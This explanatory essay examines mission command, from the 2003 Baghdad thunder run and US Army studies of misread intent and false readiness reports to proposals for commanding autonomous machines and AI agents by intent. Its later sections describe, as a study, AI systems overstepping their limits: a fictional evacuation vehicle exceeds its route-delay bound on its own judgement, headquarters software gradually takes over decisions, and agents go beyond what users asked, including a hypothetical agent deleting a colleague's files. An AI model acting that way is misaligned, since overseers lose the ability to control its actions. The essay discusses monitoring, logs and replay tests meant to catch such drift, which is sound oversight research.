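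Wallace therefore had only a limited time to order a withdrawal. By Perkins's own figures, the tanks had a reasonable reserve of fuel for the fight back out from seven until about noon. After that, an order to leave would have become more and more dangerous to obey until the trucks arrived. Both of Blount's calls seem to have come early enough for a withdrawal. Nobody had yet secured the road, so Wallace accepted a risk when he agreed to let the brigade stay, and he could still have refused it. He would also have found it hard to blame Perkins alone if the brigade had become trapped.

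### An easy case

The army has used the battle to teach mission command. Combat Studies Institute Press' *Thunder Run* (2013) interprets it through that doctrine and relies on long interviews with Perkins. West Point's Modern War Institute credits success at moments such as the fuel decision to soldiers who understood the commander's intent and "acted with disciplined initiative". In 2023 Perkins, who had retired as a four-star general and head of the army's training and doctrine command, was redesigning a West Point course on mission command with Wesley's help.

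The case supports part of what they teach, because several people acted well without waiting for detailed orders. Johnson, for example, had moved one of his platoons closer to the fighting before anyone asked for it. Perkins told Army Times that staying was no "rash decision" and came out of a year and a half of training together. This is plausible, because Wallace's questions about supplies and casualties closely matched the conditions Perkins had set for himself. Officers who had never worked together might have needed a much longer conversation.

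But the case shows little about whether officers will report when doing so is difficult or puts them at a disadvantage. Perkins could talk to his headquarters for most of the day. Radio had often failed on the drive north, but by the time the division reached Baghdad the signallers had caught up, and few commanders complained. The U.S. Marine Corps' *U.S. Marines in Iraq, 2003* suggests that senior headquarters probably received more information in this war than ever before. The Strategy Bridge's *The Myth of Mission Command*, however, claims that Blount's division ran 24 hours ahead of what corps headquarters knew. That may be true of parts of the advance, but Wallace saw the turn on 7 April as it happened.

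Guderian needed only a field telephone cable to conceal his advance, but Perkins could not have hidden his turn without switching off the trackers in his vehicles and removing the journalists, including a crew that broadcast live from the parade ground that morning. Wallace later watched Perkins on CNN, walking around a palace. Perkins could easily have concealed only his intention to stay. Nussio estimated that headquarters could get about half of what a unit would normally need to report from the tracking screens. Wallace could see where the tanks were, but he needed Blount's call to learn what Perkins wanted to do with them.

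The commanders also agreed with one another, so the episode did not test whether Perkins would have obeyed a refusal, or whether Wallace would have trusted a report from an officer whose judgement he doubted. A lieutenant who expects to disagree with a captain would learn more from a case in which the superior said no and the subordinate withdrew or openly protested.

Success made the decision look safer than it was. The government lost control of Baghdad within days, and four of the brigade's officers who later became generals received the Silver Star, a high award for bravery. Some of them told Army Times that the battle helped their careers. If the supply trucks had burned at Curley with nothing to replace them, the same decision would have left two tank battalions short of fuel in a city of about five million people. Perkins had feared another Mogadishu, where Somali fighters killed 18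 Americans in 1993. The army might still have stood by him, since he had told his superiors and they had agreed. But because he succeeded, this battle alone does not show how the army treats an officer who honestly reports a departure from orders and then fails.

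## Do officers read intent correctly and report truthfully?

Perkins correctly judged what his corps commander, Wallace, wanted, and Wallace learned of the plan in time to refuse it. Mission command depends on both, and American researchers have found problems with each. They studied only the US Army, so officers elsewhere, with different training and careers, may do better or worse.

### A test of reading intent

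Lawrence Shattuck, an army officer who taught at West Point, measured how often company commanders do what their battalion commander would want once the plan stops working. He described the experiment in *Military Review* in 2000. Four battalion-sized units took part: two armoured, one mechanised infantry and one ground cavalry. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend an area and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back. They thought they were only practising writing orders.

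Each battalion then got two invented situation reports. In one, the companies could not carry out their tasks but could still achieve what the battalion commander wanted. In the other, they had finished easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they would expect each company to do. The company commanders, given the same reports, said what they would do, and the battalion commanders judged their answers.

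The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 answers, or 53 per cent, as matching their intent. Shattuck thought this too generous. In three cases the company commander had misunderstood the situation and chosen the right action by luck. In three others the battalion commander accepted an answer substantially different from his own because the officer was thinking along the right lines. Excluding these six leaves 11 matching answers, or 34 per cent.

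The higher figure is the better guide to how often a battalion commander would have been content with the action, and the lower one to whether he could rely on the same officer next time. If a company commander misunderstands the intent but happens to choose the right action, and radios only what he is about to do, his superior has no reason to suspect the misunderstanding. He can discover it only if the officer also gives his reasons.

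Both figures are rough. For 11 matches out of 32, a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 20 to 52 per cent, and the uncertainty is greater than that because the answers came from only 16 company commanders under four superiors. Shattuck also tested only situations in which the plan had failed or run out, so he did not show that officers misread two-thirds of their orders. A company commander whose idea was better than the battalion commander's would have counted as a mismatch. The match rate in combat could be higher or lower, because officers under fire have less time to think but can see more than a written report tells them.

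### Why the answers differed

The company commanders who matched their superior's intent first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They went back to the battalion order and its statement of intent, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before moving. The others generally did not refer to the intent. One wanted to move his company to a new position, but there was no time, and the enemy would have caught it in the flank on the way. A few refused to act without more information. Some stuck to their assigned mission even when events nearby threatened the whole plan. Sometimes a company commander and his superior disagreed about what a technical term meant.

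Shattuck found no link between the company commanders' answers and how long they had served under their battalion commanders, which ranged from a week to 21 months. He could easily have missed a link with so few officers, but the result casts some doubt on Perkins's belief that a year and a half of shared training explained his brigade's success in Baghdad. Shattuck recommended a more specific kind of practice, in which a unit films the commander and the subordinates separately as they reason aloud about the same unexpected event, then has them watch the recordings together.

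Superiors also made their intent hard to read. Shattuck cites Gary Klein, who collected 97 intent statements that ranged from 21 to 484 words. Shattuck reproduces one by a brigade commander who was proud of his clear statements but spent most of this one telling each unit how to do its job. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify a mission, he replied that if the battalion got it wrong, another unit would not be able to get through. Shattuck thought this reply stated his intent much more clearly than the written statement. Dotterer's *Commander's Intent* reports that observers at army exercises noticed the same fault in company commanders. Dotterer blames poor results on long statements that blur into the plan, but gives no figures.

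A confused subordinate can ask for clarification but may not want to. In *Empowering a Mission Command Climate*, Payne retells a sergeant major's story about a brigade commander in Afghanistan who ended a briefing by checking that everyone understood. They all said yes, then started asking for clarification as soon as he left the room. This is only an anecdote, but two researchers at the US Army War College heard many like it, in which officers told superiors what the superiors seemed to want to hear.

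### 297 days of training in 256

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) cites a 2002 War College study which found that higher headquarters required company commanders to complete 297 days of training when only 256 days were available. Ten years later the army's inspector general looked at 16 locations and found none where companies preparing for deployment could complete all their mandatory training and paperwork. On the 2002 figures, a captain who spent every available day on required training would have finished about 86 per cent of it, yet units almost always reported 100 per cent.

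Wong and Gerras held discussions with scores of officers, including captains at two bases, majors at Fort Leavenworth, staff officers in the Pentagon and former battalion and brigade commanders. Many first insisted that they had never made a false report. After about twenty minutes they would start to talk about "fudging" or "checking the box", and then they made admissions more easily. A captain described squads of nine in which the cleverest soldier took an online course nine times, so that everyone had a certificate. Another had reported for months that 90 per cent of his vehicles were ready, knowing that they would break down if anyone ordered them to move.

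The people who received these reports often knew they were false. When Wong and Gerras asked a Pentagon staff officer whether units sent in inaccurate data, the officer replied, "Sure, I used to do it when I was down there."

An officer who skips required training has departed from an order. Under the German rule of 1933, which covered departures through failure as well as by choice, he would have had to report it. Nobody could do all the tasks required of the American officers, so they had to decide which to drop, and many of them probably chose sensibly. But they then certified that they had dropped nothing, so their superiors never had to acknowledge that they were asking for too much.

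Officers disagreed about whether this dishonesty extended to combat reports. One told Wong and Gerras that reports of enemy contact and casualties were prompt and accurate because everybody knew what they were for. But in Iraq and Afghanistan, headquarters wanted a set of illustrated slides after every contact with the enemy, and a senior officer said that some people stopped reporting contacts to avoid making the slides. A captain copied material from his old slides whenever something similar happened.

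Two other cases from the wars are closer to the departures of Guderian and Kluck. In one, some companies in a battalion answered mortar or rocket fire without asking permission and without an accurate location for the enemy. They were in a remote area and thought they were unlikely to hit civilians. People in the battalion knew and said nothing. In the other, a bomb injured a platoon leader and the lieutenant who was about to take over. Their captain falsified how far one of them had been from the explosion, because the true distance might have led to an order to evacuate a lieutenant during the handover, leaving the platoon without a leader.

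The captain knew what that report was for, and falsified it for that reason. Making reports more useful would therefore solve only part of the problem. It would help with the slides and the online courses, but officers would still have a motive to hide the truth when they expect it to bring an unwelcome order, as Guderian did when he laid his telephone cable.

Wong and Gerras relied on conversations, not a survey, so they cannot say what share of army reports is false. Some of their examples are trivial, and officers may have enjoyed telling them. But senders and recipients of reports described the same habits. War College researchers had already found inaccurate reporting "rampant" in 1970, and every rank they sampled, from first lieutenant to brigadier general, had noticed it.

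### The army's response

The army did not dispute the findings. John McHugh, its civilian head, said the army should take a "holistic view" of its training requirements but offered no specifics, according to Army Times' *Army Secretary McHugh, ethics experts tackle report on officers lying* (2015). Colonel John Vermeesch, deputy director of the army's ethics centre, agreed that officers should be able to tell a superior that they could achieve only 85 per cent of a task. He believed the army "will not punish someone for being candid and telling the truth".

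The officers in the discussions expected otherwise. One pointed out that a company commander who truthfully reported 85 per cent would be the only one in the army to do so, and would look like a failure beside the others. The army was shrinking at the time, and officers were competing to stay in. Honesty could hurt such a commander even without formal punishment, because a superior who believed both an honest report and an inflated one would conclude that the honest commander had done worse.

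For this reason, Wong and Gerras's proposals that don't rely on courage seem the most promising. They wanted a central authority to weigh all the requirements together and cut them to what units could do. For minor matters, they wanted the army to check compliance by sampling or audit instead of asking officers to vouch for it. They also asked leaders to accept reports of 85 per cent compliance, which would be close to the truth, judging by the 2002 figures.

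### Do officers feel free to use their initiative?

The army's own survey from the same year had more positive results. Riley, Cavanaugh and colleagues (2016), in *2015 Center for Army Leadership Annual Survey of Army Leadership (CASAL)*, analysed answers from 20,015 soldiers between the ranks of sergeant and colonel. Some 76 per cent said they could decide how best to do their duties, and 75 per cent said they could learn from honest mistakes. For each principle of mission command, between 71 and 78 per cent rated their immediate superior as effective.

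These answers are weak evidence about departures from orders. Deciding how to do one's duties is the mildest of Sonnenberger's three kinds of initiative, and a soldier may have that freedom without being allowed to drop a task. Senior people also tend to answer such surveys more favourably than junior ones. Only a third of those who received performance counselling said it covered how well they practised mission command, so superiors were not giving mission command much attention.

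In the survey, 87 per cent of leaders also got a good rating for living up to the army's values, which include honour and integrity. That is consistent with Wong and Gerras. Officers who had stopped thinking of a false certificate as a lie would answer such a question sincerely, and they would not have twenty minutes to reconsider while filling in a questionnaire.

The 2015 figures are now old, and the army surveyed its leaders again in October and November 2022, as Moshier announced in *Center for Army Profession Annual Survey of Army Leadership*. In February 2023, Army Times published a separate survey by Captain Lindsay Gabow in *The Army doesn't know why junior officers are leaving* (2023). Junior officers' most common reason for leaving was lack of autonomy, or of control over their present and future, which more than 40 per cent chose. This is weak evidence about initiative, because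 Gabow recruited people through social media, West Point graduates were overrepresented, and an officer who cannot choose where to live may still have plenty of freedom in the field.

The army's leaders have been less satisfied than the 2015 survey suggests. In 2013 a task force set up by the U.S. Army's chief of staff recommended that the army "dedicate itself to practicing mission command". In his foreword to *Mission Command in the 21st Century* (Finney and Klug, eds., 2016), Lieutenant General Robert Brown wrote that leaders had consistently used mission command in combat but that its practice in barracks and training was "less apparent". General Milley said, "We preach Mission Command, but we don't necessarily practice it" from day to day (quoted in Voss, 2019, *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of Mission Command*). General Stephen Townsend, who ran the army's training and doctrine,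 admitted that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere".

Milley wanted officers to practise mission command even on administrative tasks, because they would fight as they had trained. That is harder when headquarters has already filled their calendar. According to Voss, senior leaders believed that mandatory training had taken away junior leaders' chances to lead and build trust. The overload that led officers to sign false certificates thus also left them less time to learn how their superiors thought.

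The army's main response in 2019 was a new edition of its manual. Major Ryan Alexander, a student at the US Army's staff college, counted four rewrites of that manual and five of a related one since 2003, and thought the constant changes had caused confusion. In a 2019 article in War Room, the Army War College's online journal, Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell doubted that any doctrine could fix the underlying lack of trust and the bureaucracy's aversion to risk. They are probably right, since the older manuals already stated the duty to report clearly enough for an officer who felt safe following it.

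### What a late report costs

Misreading a superior's intent does less damage if the superior finds out quickly. As a rough rule, the average damage is the chance of a misreading, times the damage done by each hour of wrong action, times the number of hours until the superior knows and can correct it.

In a hypothetical example, a company commander whose plan has failed has a one-in-two chance of misreading the superior's intent, close to the 15 mismatches in 32 that Shattuck's battalion commanders counted. A wrong move blocks a road and holds up 40 supply trucks, losing 40 truck-hours every hour. If the superior finds out after six hours, the average loss is 0.5 × 40 × 6, or 120 truck-hours. If the company commander reports on setting off and gets an answer in 15 minutes, the chance of error is the same, but the average loss falls to 0.5 × 40 × 0.25, or 5 truck-hours.

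Asking first avoids the mistake if the superior answers correctly, but the company stands idle for those 15 minutes. If an idle hour loses only 8 truck-hours, asking loses 2 and is better than acting. If tanks are about to arrive at a broken bridge and an idle hour loses 60 truck-hours, asking loses 15, three times as much as acting and reporting at once.

The officer should ask first whenever an hour's delay would lose fewer truck-hours than the chance of a misreading times the truck-hours lost by acting on a misreading for an hour. That product is 20 truck-hours here, or about 26 on Shattuck's stricter count of 21 mismatches in 32. The length of the wait does not affect the choice as long as the company can turn round without further loss, because a longer wait increases both losses in the same proportion.

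The wait does matter when a mistake cannot be undone. Suppose a wrong move also destroys trucks and supplies worth 200 truck-hours, much as Sponeck's division lost most of its vehicles in its retreat. Acting now then loses 100 truck-hours on average, plus 20 for every hour until the answer comes. Even if waiting idle loses 60 an hour, asking first is better when the answer takes less than two and a half hours. The American advice to act when in doubt therefore suits moves that a unit can easily reverse.

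All of this depends on the officer telling the truth. If one officer in five hides a departure, and the superior discovers it only after six hours, the average loss in the original example rises from 5 truck-hours to 28, of which 24 come from the hidden departures. Halving the chance of a misreading through better training would reduce the average loss to 14 truck-hours, while getting every officer to report would reduce it to 5. In practice, honest reporting might help even more, because officers who hide a departure have often guessed, as Guderian had, that their superior would forbid it.

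## Proposals to command military machines by intent

Robots don't compete for promotion, so they lack one of the motives that led American officers to sign false reports. Several military writers now propose treating such machines as subordinates and giving them a purpose instead of a list of movements. Jensen and Kwon (2025), in *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, suggest that a soldier could give a swarm of drones the commander's intent, along with limits and preferences. The software could reply with an estimate of the mission's chance of success. The soldier and the software would need common points of reference, which human officers get from shared training. The army would have to collect these as data for the machines.

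Armed forces are already buying AI agents for headquarters work. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems and offer commanders options, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026). Commanding a machine by intent goes further than asking it for options, because the machine receives a mission and decides how to carry it out.

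### Command instead of control

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) offers the idea as a replacement for "meaningful human control", a term from the debate over weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Definitions of meaningful human control vary, but most require that operators have good training and information, that they have the means and time to intervene, that the system behave predictably, and that someone be accountable for it from design to disposal.

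Hepworth and colleagues object mainly to the demand for intervention. Constant supervision needs a constant radio link, which an enemy can jam, and the machine loses its speed advantage if a human has to follow every step. They want the commander to set the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and the machine to choose its own actions within limits that the army has tested and certified. The machine could also divide its mission and delegate parts to other machines. They call this arrangement "human command, AI-supported control".

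Meaningful human control and meaningful human command are more alike than their names suggest. As Hepworth and colleagues define it, meaningful human control doesn't require anyone to steer the machine, and their alternative, meaningful human command, still includes firm limits and frequent reports. The main difference is that if the radio fails and nobody can stop the machine, it is no longer under meaningful human control, but it may carry on under meaningful human command.

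### An evacuation by robot vehicle

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded and needs surgery, but anti-aircraft weapons nearby make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. The commander gives the job to an uncrewed ground vehicle and tells it in ordinary language what to achieve.

The vehicle offers three routes. One is fast but crosses open ground, one follows a partly covered track that debris may block, and one is well hidden but slow and steep. The commander chooses the covered track, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and adds two reporting rules. The vehicle must report immediately if its exposure to detection rises above normal limits, and it must notify the commander and make a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the expected travel time. Before leaving, the vehicle repeats back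 its mission, route and main limits.

The vehicle raises more dust than expected on dry ground, so it slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2 to 3 per cent to the journey. It tells the commander, who agrees. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle reports this, the extra risk of a breakdown and that the casualty is stable, but the message fails. It sends another saying that it is in a communications dead zone and is taking the detour at once. The commander receives the news when the vehicle is partway round, and approves.

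Hepworth and colleagues don't say how long the journey takes. If it took 40 minutes, the commander's limit would be two minutes, and the detour would exceed it by 48 seconds.

This closely follows the American sequence for human subordinates. The vehicle tries to consult its commander, acts when it can't, and reports as soon as the link allows. Its decision might also pass the stricter German test, since the tree made the ordered route impossible and the radio was dead. But that test requires urgency, and the casualty was stable. The dust message had got through earlier, so the vehicle could perhaps have driven back a short way and tried the radio again. Hepworth and colleagues don't discuss this option.

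The order also has a gap, because its 5 per cent rule applies only to changes of route. The vehicle could slow down by 3 per cent again and again without having to report a delay. A human driver would probably infer that the commander cared about the total delay. The vehicle reported its first slowdown anyway, but a real one would do so only if its designers had told it to or it had made the same inference.

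Before it leaves, the vehicle in the story gives its commander the options and their risks. It sends regular updates on the way and reports each decision that affects the limits. It also keeps a log for the surgeons and reviews its own performance afterwards. But the story can't show that a real machine would do any of this, because Hepworth and colleagues decided what the vehicle did and how the journey ended. They describe the vehicle as fictional, yet they use its success as evidence when they judge which principles of mission command suit machines.

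### Which principles suit a machine?

Robert Bunker, a security scholar at the US Army War College, asked in 2020 whether the army's principles of mission command could apply to armed robots. He had doubts, partly because machines have no morals or emotions, "nor do they understand honor, integrity or self-sacrifice" (quoted by AUSA, the army association that published his paper). Hepworth and colleagues report and revise his ratings.

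| Principle | Bunker | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Not rated |

**Mutual trust.** Officers come to trust each other through shared experience. A commander can learn to rely on a machine, but the machine does not trust the commander in return. Soldiers may also misread a machine's behavior. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a robot supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because a quirk in its software gives too much weight to familiar data. The soldiers could easily think it had grown fond of the sergeant.

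The Forge's *autonomous systems auftragstaktik and governance* notes that, in Australian doctrine, mission command needs a high level of mutual trust. On a strict reading, nobody can exercise mission command over a machine, because a machine cannot trust its commander. This may matter less for reporting. Officers need to trust their superiors before they will admit bad news, but a machine can report it without that trust, provided nothing in its design rewards it for appearing to succeed.

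**Shared understanding.** Bunker rates this "partly" because there is no agreement on whether machines can share an understanding of moral situations as well as technical ones. Hepworth and colleagues think a working model of the mission, its limits and the commander's intent is enough. But they also say that researchers measure only how well humans understand machines, and that the machine's understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined", which fits Bunker's rating better than their own.

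A statement of intent can set bounds on what a machine may do, but in the confusion of battle the machine may not be able to tell what situation it is in. Orders work well for fairly simple tasks, such as "take this soldier to the hospital". A broader mission, such as "keep the valley quiet", implies many actions that nobody states, so the machine would have to work out almost everything itself.

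Hepworth and colleagues answer that orders of this kind suit machines well, because they give a goal and constraints and leave the method open. This is true once someone has translated the purpose into a form the machine can process, which they accept is still necessary. Even then, matching a commander's intent is a lot to expect of software. Shattuck's company commanders were trained officers, and by the more generous count they matched their superiors' intent in only about half of their answers.

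**Disciplined initiative.** Hepworth and colleagues describe Bunker's concern that complex surroundings make a machine more likely to misread its task and exceed its authority. They reply that a machine can take initiative within bounds. But in their story, which ends well, the vehicle exceeds the 5 per cent bound on its own judgement, which is what Bunker was worried about.

In both assessments, machines are capable of risk acceptance because they can estimate the chances of detection or breakdown and compare routes on that basis. This seems too generous, because calculating a risk is different from accepting it. In the story, the commander accepts the risk by choosing a route, and the vehicle loses nothing if the soldier dies.

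Bunker's "yes" rating for competence is easier to defend, since an army can test whether a vehicle can cross rough ground or find its way. Hepworth and colleagues leave competence out of their revised ratings, apparently because fewer armies list it as a principle. But the commander they describe still relies on the vehicle's competence, because the army trained and certified the vehicle for such missions months earlier.

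### Limits written beforehand

The philosopher Kate Devitt had already used the phrase "meaningful human command" for a more restrictive idea. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) notes that some systems, such as automatic defences against cyberattacks, act too fast for people to follow, while others, such as a surveillance drone crossing an ocean, act so slowly that people stop paying attention. Devitt therefore proposes that the commander make the decisions beforehand, when there is time to think.

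In an advance control directive, a commander would state what a machine may do while nobody can intervene. The idea is modeled on the advance care directive in medicine, which states the treatments a patient wants given or withheld once he or she can no longer decide.

The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and experts in operations and simulation. They would run the system through many scenarios, slowing down the fast ones and speeding up the slow ones so that people could follow each decision. The directive would set out the permitted missions, terrain and weather, the legal obligations, and the commander's goals and attitude to risk. It would also specify who was responsible for which functions and what the machine had to record. In the field, the machine would compare its surroundings with the scenarios and carry out the actions authorised for them. It would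 give the commander its record when communications resumed.

Devitt says a machine under this scheme will be incapable of "deviating from an authorized set of actions". If the robot vehicle had such a directive, the commander would have had to anticipate a blocked track and a dead radio. The directive might allow any detour that added no more than 10 per cent and otherwise require the vehicle to turn back. The vehicle would then take the same 7 per cent detour, but it would be following its instructions and would have no departure to report.

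The scheme is weakest when something unforeseen happens. Suppose a second wounded soldier waves at the vehicle from the side of the track. If the directive doesn't mention this, the vehicle drives past. A vehicle acting on intent might stop, or it might give its passenger priority and drive on. Devitt raises a similar case, in which an autonomous vessel passes a stranded boat with Australian citizens aboard and would have to reveal its position to help. Devitt argues that commanders must take responsibility for what the machine fails to do as well as what it does, so they should settle such questions during planning.

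Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record. A patient's condition changes quickly, few conversations cover enough possibilities, and a good deal of evidence suggests that directives don't improve the outcomes that matter. Devitt hopes that machines will be easier to plan for, because a commander can restrict what a machine does. That is plausible for a robot searching a mine for survivors, one of Devitt's examples, but less so for a machine facing an enemy who is trying to surprise it.

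The two proposals also need reports at different times. Hepworth and colleagues rely on messages during the mission so that the commander can correct the machine, which is impossible whenever the radio fails. Devitt's scheme can work without messages during the mission. It relies on planning beforehand and on the record afterwards, which shows whether the machine kept to the directive and whether the directive was any good.

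A complete record of a long voyage would be too dull to read carefully. Devitt suggests condensing the log by leaving out uneventful hours and highlighting changes. This saves the commander's time, but whoever designs the filter decides what counts as an event. If an undersea drone scrapes a protected reef and the filter classes the contact as routine, the commander may never hear of it.

Devitt's approach seems better for irreversible actions, such as firing a torpedo, while Hepworth and colleagues' approach suits moves that are easy to reverse.

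### Detecting a shift of authority

The vehicle in the story exceeded its authority once and reported it, but software in a headquarters could take over decisions gradually, without anyone having decided that it should. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that passes guidance and news between several levels of command and changes priorities as the situation develops. A change may reflect new intelligence, as the commander wants, or a misreading of the commander's intent. The output looks the same in both cases, as with the captain's move to the ford.

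Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and looked for methods that could tell such cases apart. Testers would first run the system many times on the same task, with the same software, tools and starting memory, to measure how much its behaviour varies. Once the system is in service, monitoring software would flag behaviour outside that range. Investigators could then use detailed logs to trace what the system consulted and did, and replay the recorded run with one thing changed.

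For example, suppose the system moves fuel from one brigade to another ten minutes after receiving a report of enemy tanks. The testers replay the events 20 times with the report and 20 times without it. If the system moves the fuel 19 times with the report and twice without it, the report probably explains the decision. If it also moves the fuel 18 times without the report, something else caused the decision, and the testers have to look for it in the system's memory or its reading of the orders.

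Memory is a particular problem because it can change how a system behaves while its software stays the same. The army's test certificate then no longer quite matches the system in use. One remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the certified version, feed it a sample of the live inputs and compare its behavior with the live system's. If the army instead keeps updating the version it compares against, it may come to accept a slow drift as normal.

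These checks do not depend on the machine's own account. In the evacuation story, the commander learned about the fallen tree only from the vehicle, but a separate record of the vehicle's camera and position would let someone confirm that the tree was there. However, logs can show which information a system used without showing which piece caused the decision. Richard and colleagues inferred most of the problems from existing research and did not test a system in operation. Many of the methods they recommend are still unproven in military headquarters.

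Authority can also pass to a machine while a human formally keeps it. In another example from Richard and colleagues, software continually proposes new tasks for units and an officer approves them. The software sets the pace, so the officer has least time to think when the fighting is busiest. An approval rate of 99 per cent could mean that the recommendations are good or that the officer has stopped checking them. Richard and colleagues therefore want units to record rejections and the reasons for them. During exercises, a unit could also insert a few recommendations it knows to be bad and count how many the officer catches.

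Command by negation is even more vulnerable to this problem, since the action goes ahead unless the superior intervenes. Richard and colleagues leave largely open the question of how well humans supervise such systems, though the armed forces' promises of human oversight depend on the answer.

### The case for deciding centrally

With better information, senior commanders might not need to delegate decisions to either a captain or a machine. Two officers treat this as a danger in 2025 papers summarised by the US Army. Captain Stephanie Albanese warned that when AI gives every level of command the same live picture, senior officers will have what they need to decide quickly, and speed may take priority over mission command. Major Salvatore Corrado, like Matei and Reed, expected that senior commanders with live data would be tempted to intervene, and added that this damages trust.

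Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, see it more as an opportunity. They argue that delegation made sense when only the commander on the spot could see the battle. A distant headquarters can now see and hear it too, and can detect radio signals and computer activity that no soldier can sense unaided. But few officers at any level are brilliant at understanding why something is happening and what to do about it, so that ability is still scarce. The paper gives the example of Apollo 13, whose astronauts relied on engineers on the ground to help them improvise an air filter.

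Hill and Niemi's alternative, flexive command, gives each decision to whoever understands the situation best and can still act in time. The choice depends on how quickly decisions must follow one another, how complex the problem is, how difficult communication is, and what the strategic and political consequences of failure would be. A risk of nuclear war favours a higher level of command, while rapid change and poor communications favour a lower one. Hill and Niemi therefore accept the main reason for mission command when communications fail, but they don't want delegation to be the default everywhere.

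They expect automated combat units to move human control up the chain of command, because machines that coordinate with one another at high speed would leave a junior officer no time to intervene usefully. This is more compatible with Hepworth and colleagues' proposal than it seems, because the machines could make the fast decisions while a senior commander set their purpose. But the person responsible for the machines would then be further removed from their actions.

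Flexive command would divide the decisions in the evacuation sensibly. Headquarters knows most about the anti-aircraft weapons, so it should decide whether to send an aircraft. The vehicle has the best view of the tree. A medic who is watching the casualty's vital signs can best judge whether a longer journey is safe, so the medic should make that decision if the radio is working. If it isn't, the vehicle has to act on what the medic and commander told it earlier.

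It is hard to tell who understands the situation best before the outcome is known. In September 1914 Kluck believed that he did, but he and headquarters each lacked facts that the other had. Without reports from both, nobody could have known which of them should decide. Hill and Niemi present flexive command as an early idea with few simple prescriptions, and they don't solve this problem.

*The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* similarly argues that commanders should tighten or loosen control as an operation develops, because AI can both strengthen a central headquarters and help small units at the front decide for themselves. The drawback is that everyone then has to know who holds authority at a given moment.

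### Who answers for a mistake?

The German rule of 1933 let an officer change a mission and made him solely responsible for the result. Hepworth and colleagues would give a machine some of the same freedom, but a machine can't carry the responsibility. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out that a court can convict and punish a commander who makes a serious mistake, but can't do this to a robot. The article accepts that humans also break laws and make errors, and that people may be irrational to reject a robot taxi that is safer than an average driver. It still calls for human accountability, because citizens need courts that can correct the state when it misuses its power.

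Hepworth and colleagues reply that a chain of human decisions always lies behind a machine's deployment. The commander keeps authority over the mission, and under the army's existing rules the whole unit is accountable, rather than a single operator with a stop button. They are right that people remain involved, but a long chain can also let each person blame the next, and holding a whole unit accountable does not establish whom a court should charge.

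Devitt argues that commanders can be held responsible only if they chose freely, knew the relevant facts and were able to act on them. Someone who signs under pressure, or with only partial information about the machine, does not meet these conditions. Devitt also warns about soldiers taking the blame for systems they had no real power over. An advance control directive is meant to prevent this by giving the commander time and expert advice, and by producing a document that investigators can compare with the machine's record.

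Suppose the wounded soldier dies during the detour. Under Hepworth and colleagues' scheme, the commander would have to answer for the death, but could fairly say that the vehicle broke the 5 per cent limit and set off before approval came. The designers could say that the commander's intent allowed the detour. The inquiry would be simpler under Devitt's scheme. The commander who signed the directive would be responsible if it allowed the detour. Otherwise the vehicle malfunctioned, and investigators would turn to the people who built and certified it.

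The commander in the story could have had much of this clarity without a full directive by adding one sentence to the order: "If you can't reach me, you may add up to 10 per cent; beyond that, stop and keep trying." The commander would then have authorised the 7 per cent detour before the vehicle left.

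## AI agents that depart from instructions: published rules and incidents in 2026

Few people who give a software agent a task would think to add a sentence like that. They type a line or two, perhaps asking it to book a train or find a public record, and go off to do something else. The agent has to work out the limits from what it can infer and from general rules its developer trained it to follow. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their rules, and in autumn 2026 both described models that had gone beyond what anyone asked.

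### Trying to do what the principal wants

Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Clarifying "AI alignment"* (2018) that an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. This definition is widely used, and researchers now call it intent alignment to distinguish it from larger aims such as AI that is good for humanity as a whole.

An agent can depart from the letter of an instruction and still meet the definition, because people want things they don't spell out. Suppose again that an agent has to book the nine o'clock train and finds that it is cancelled. If the agent books the half past nine coach because it thinks its principal mainly wants to get to a meeting, it is intent-aligned. An agent that knowingly buys a ticket for the cancelled train because the website still sells one is not intent-aligned, even though it has followed the instruction.

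Christiano's definition also allows for honest mistakes. In his example, an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because it was trying to please them. Most of Shattuck's company commanders would probably have met this definition, including many whose answers their superiors rejected. Intent alignment is roughly what an army hopes for in a loyal officer. Mission command adds training, a stated intent and a duty to report, because a loyal officer can still be wrong about what the superior wants.

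The definition doesn't require a report. One could argue that it implies a duty to report, since most principals want to know what an agent did in their name, but an agent could also infer that a busy principal would rather not hear about it. Practical advice on agents can also omit the duty to report departures. For example, a former British army intelligence officer who writes as rob137 recommends a form of mission command for AI agents that write software, in which the user states the result, the resources and the constraints, says how the work will be checked, and lets the model propose the method. This advice doesn't include reporting departures. Checking the result only partly makes up for the omission, because a test can show that a program works but not that the agent deleted a colleague's files to make room for it.

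Seth Herd, an alignment researcher, added consultation to the idea in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). Under "do what I mean and check", the AI follows instructions as its principal means them. If it is unsure of the meaning, or if the action could have large effects, it first explains what it plans to do and gets confirmation. Herd was concerned with future systems as capable as people, which might make irreversible mistakes, but the approach applies equally to tasks like buying a train ticket.

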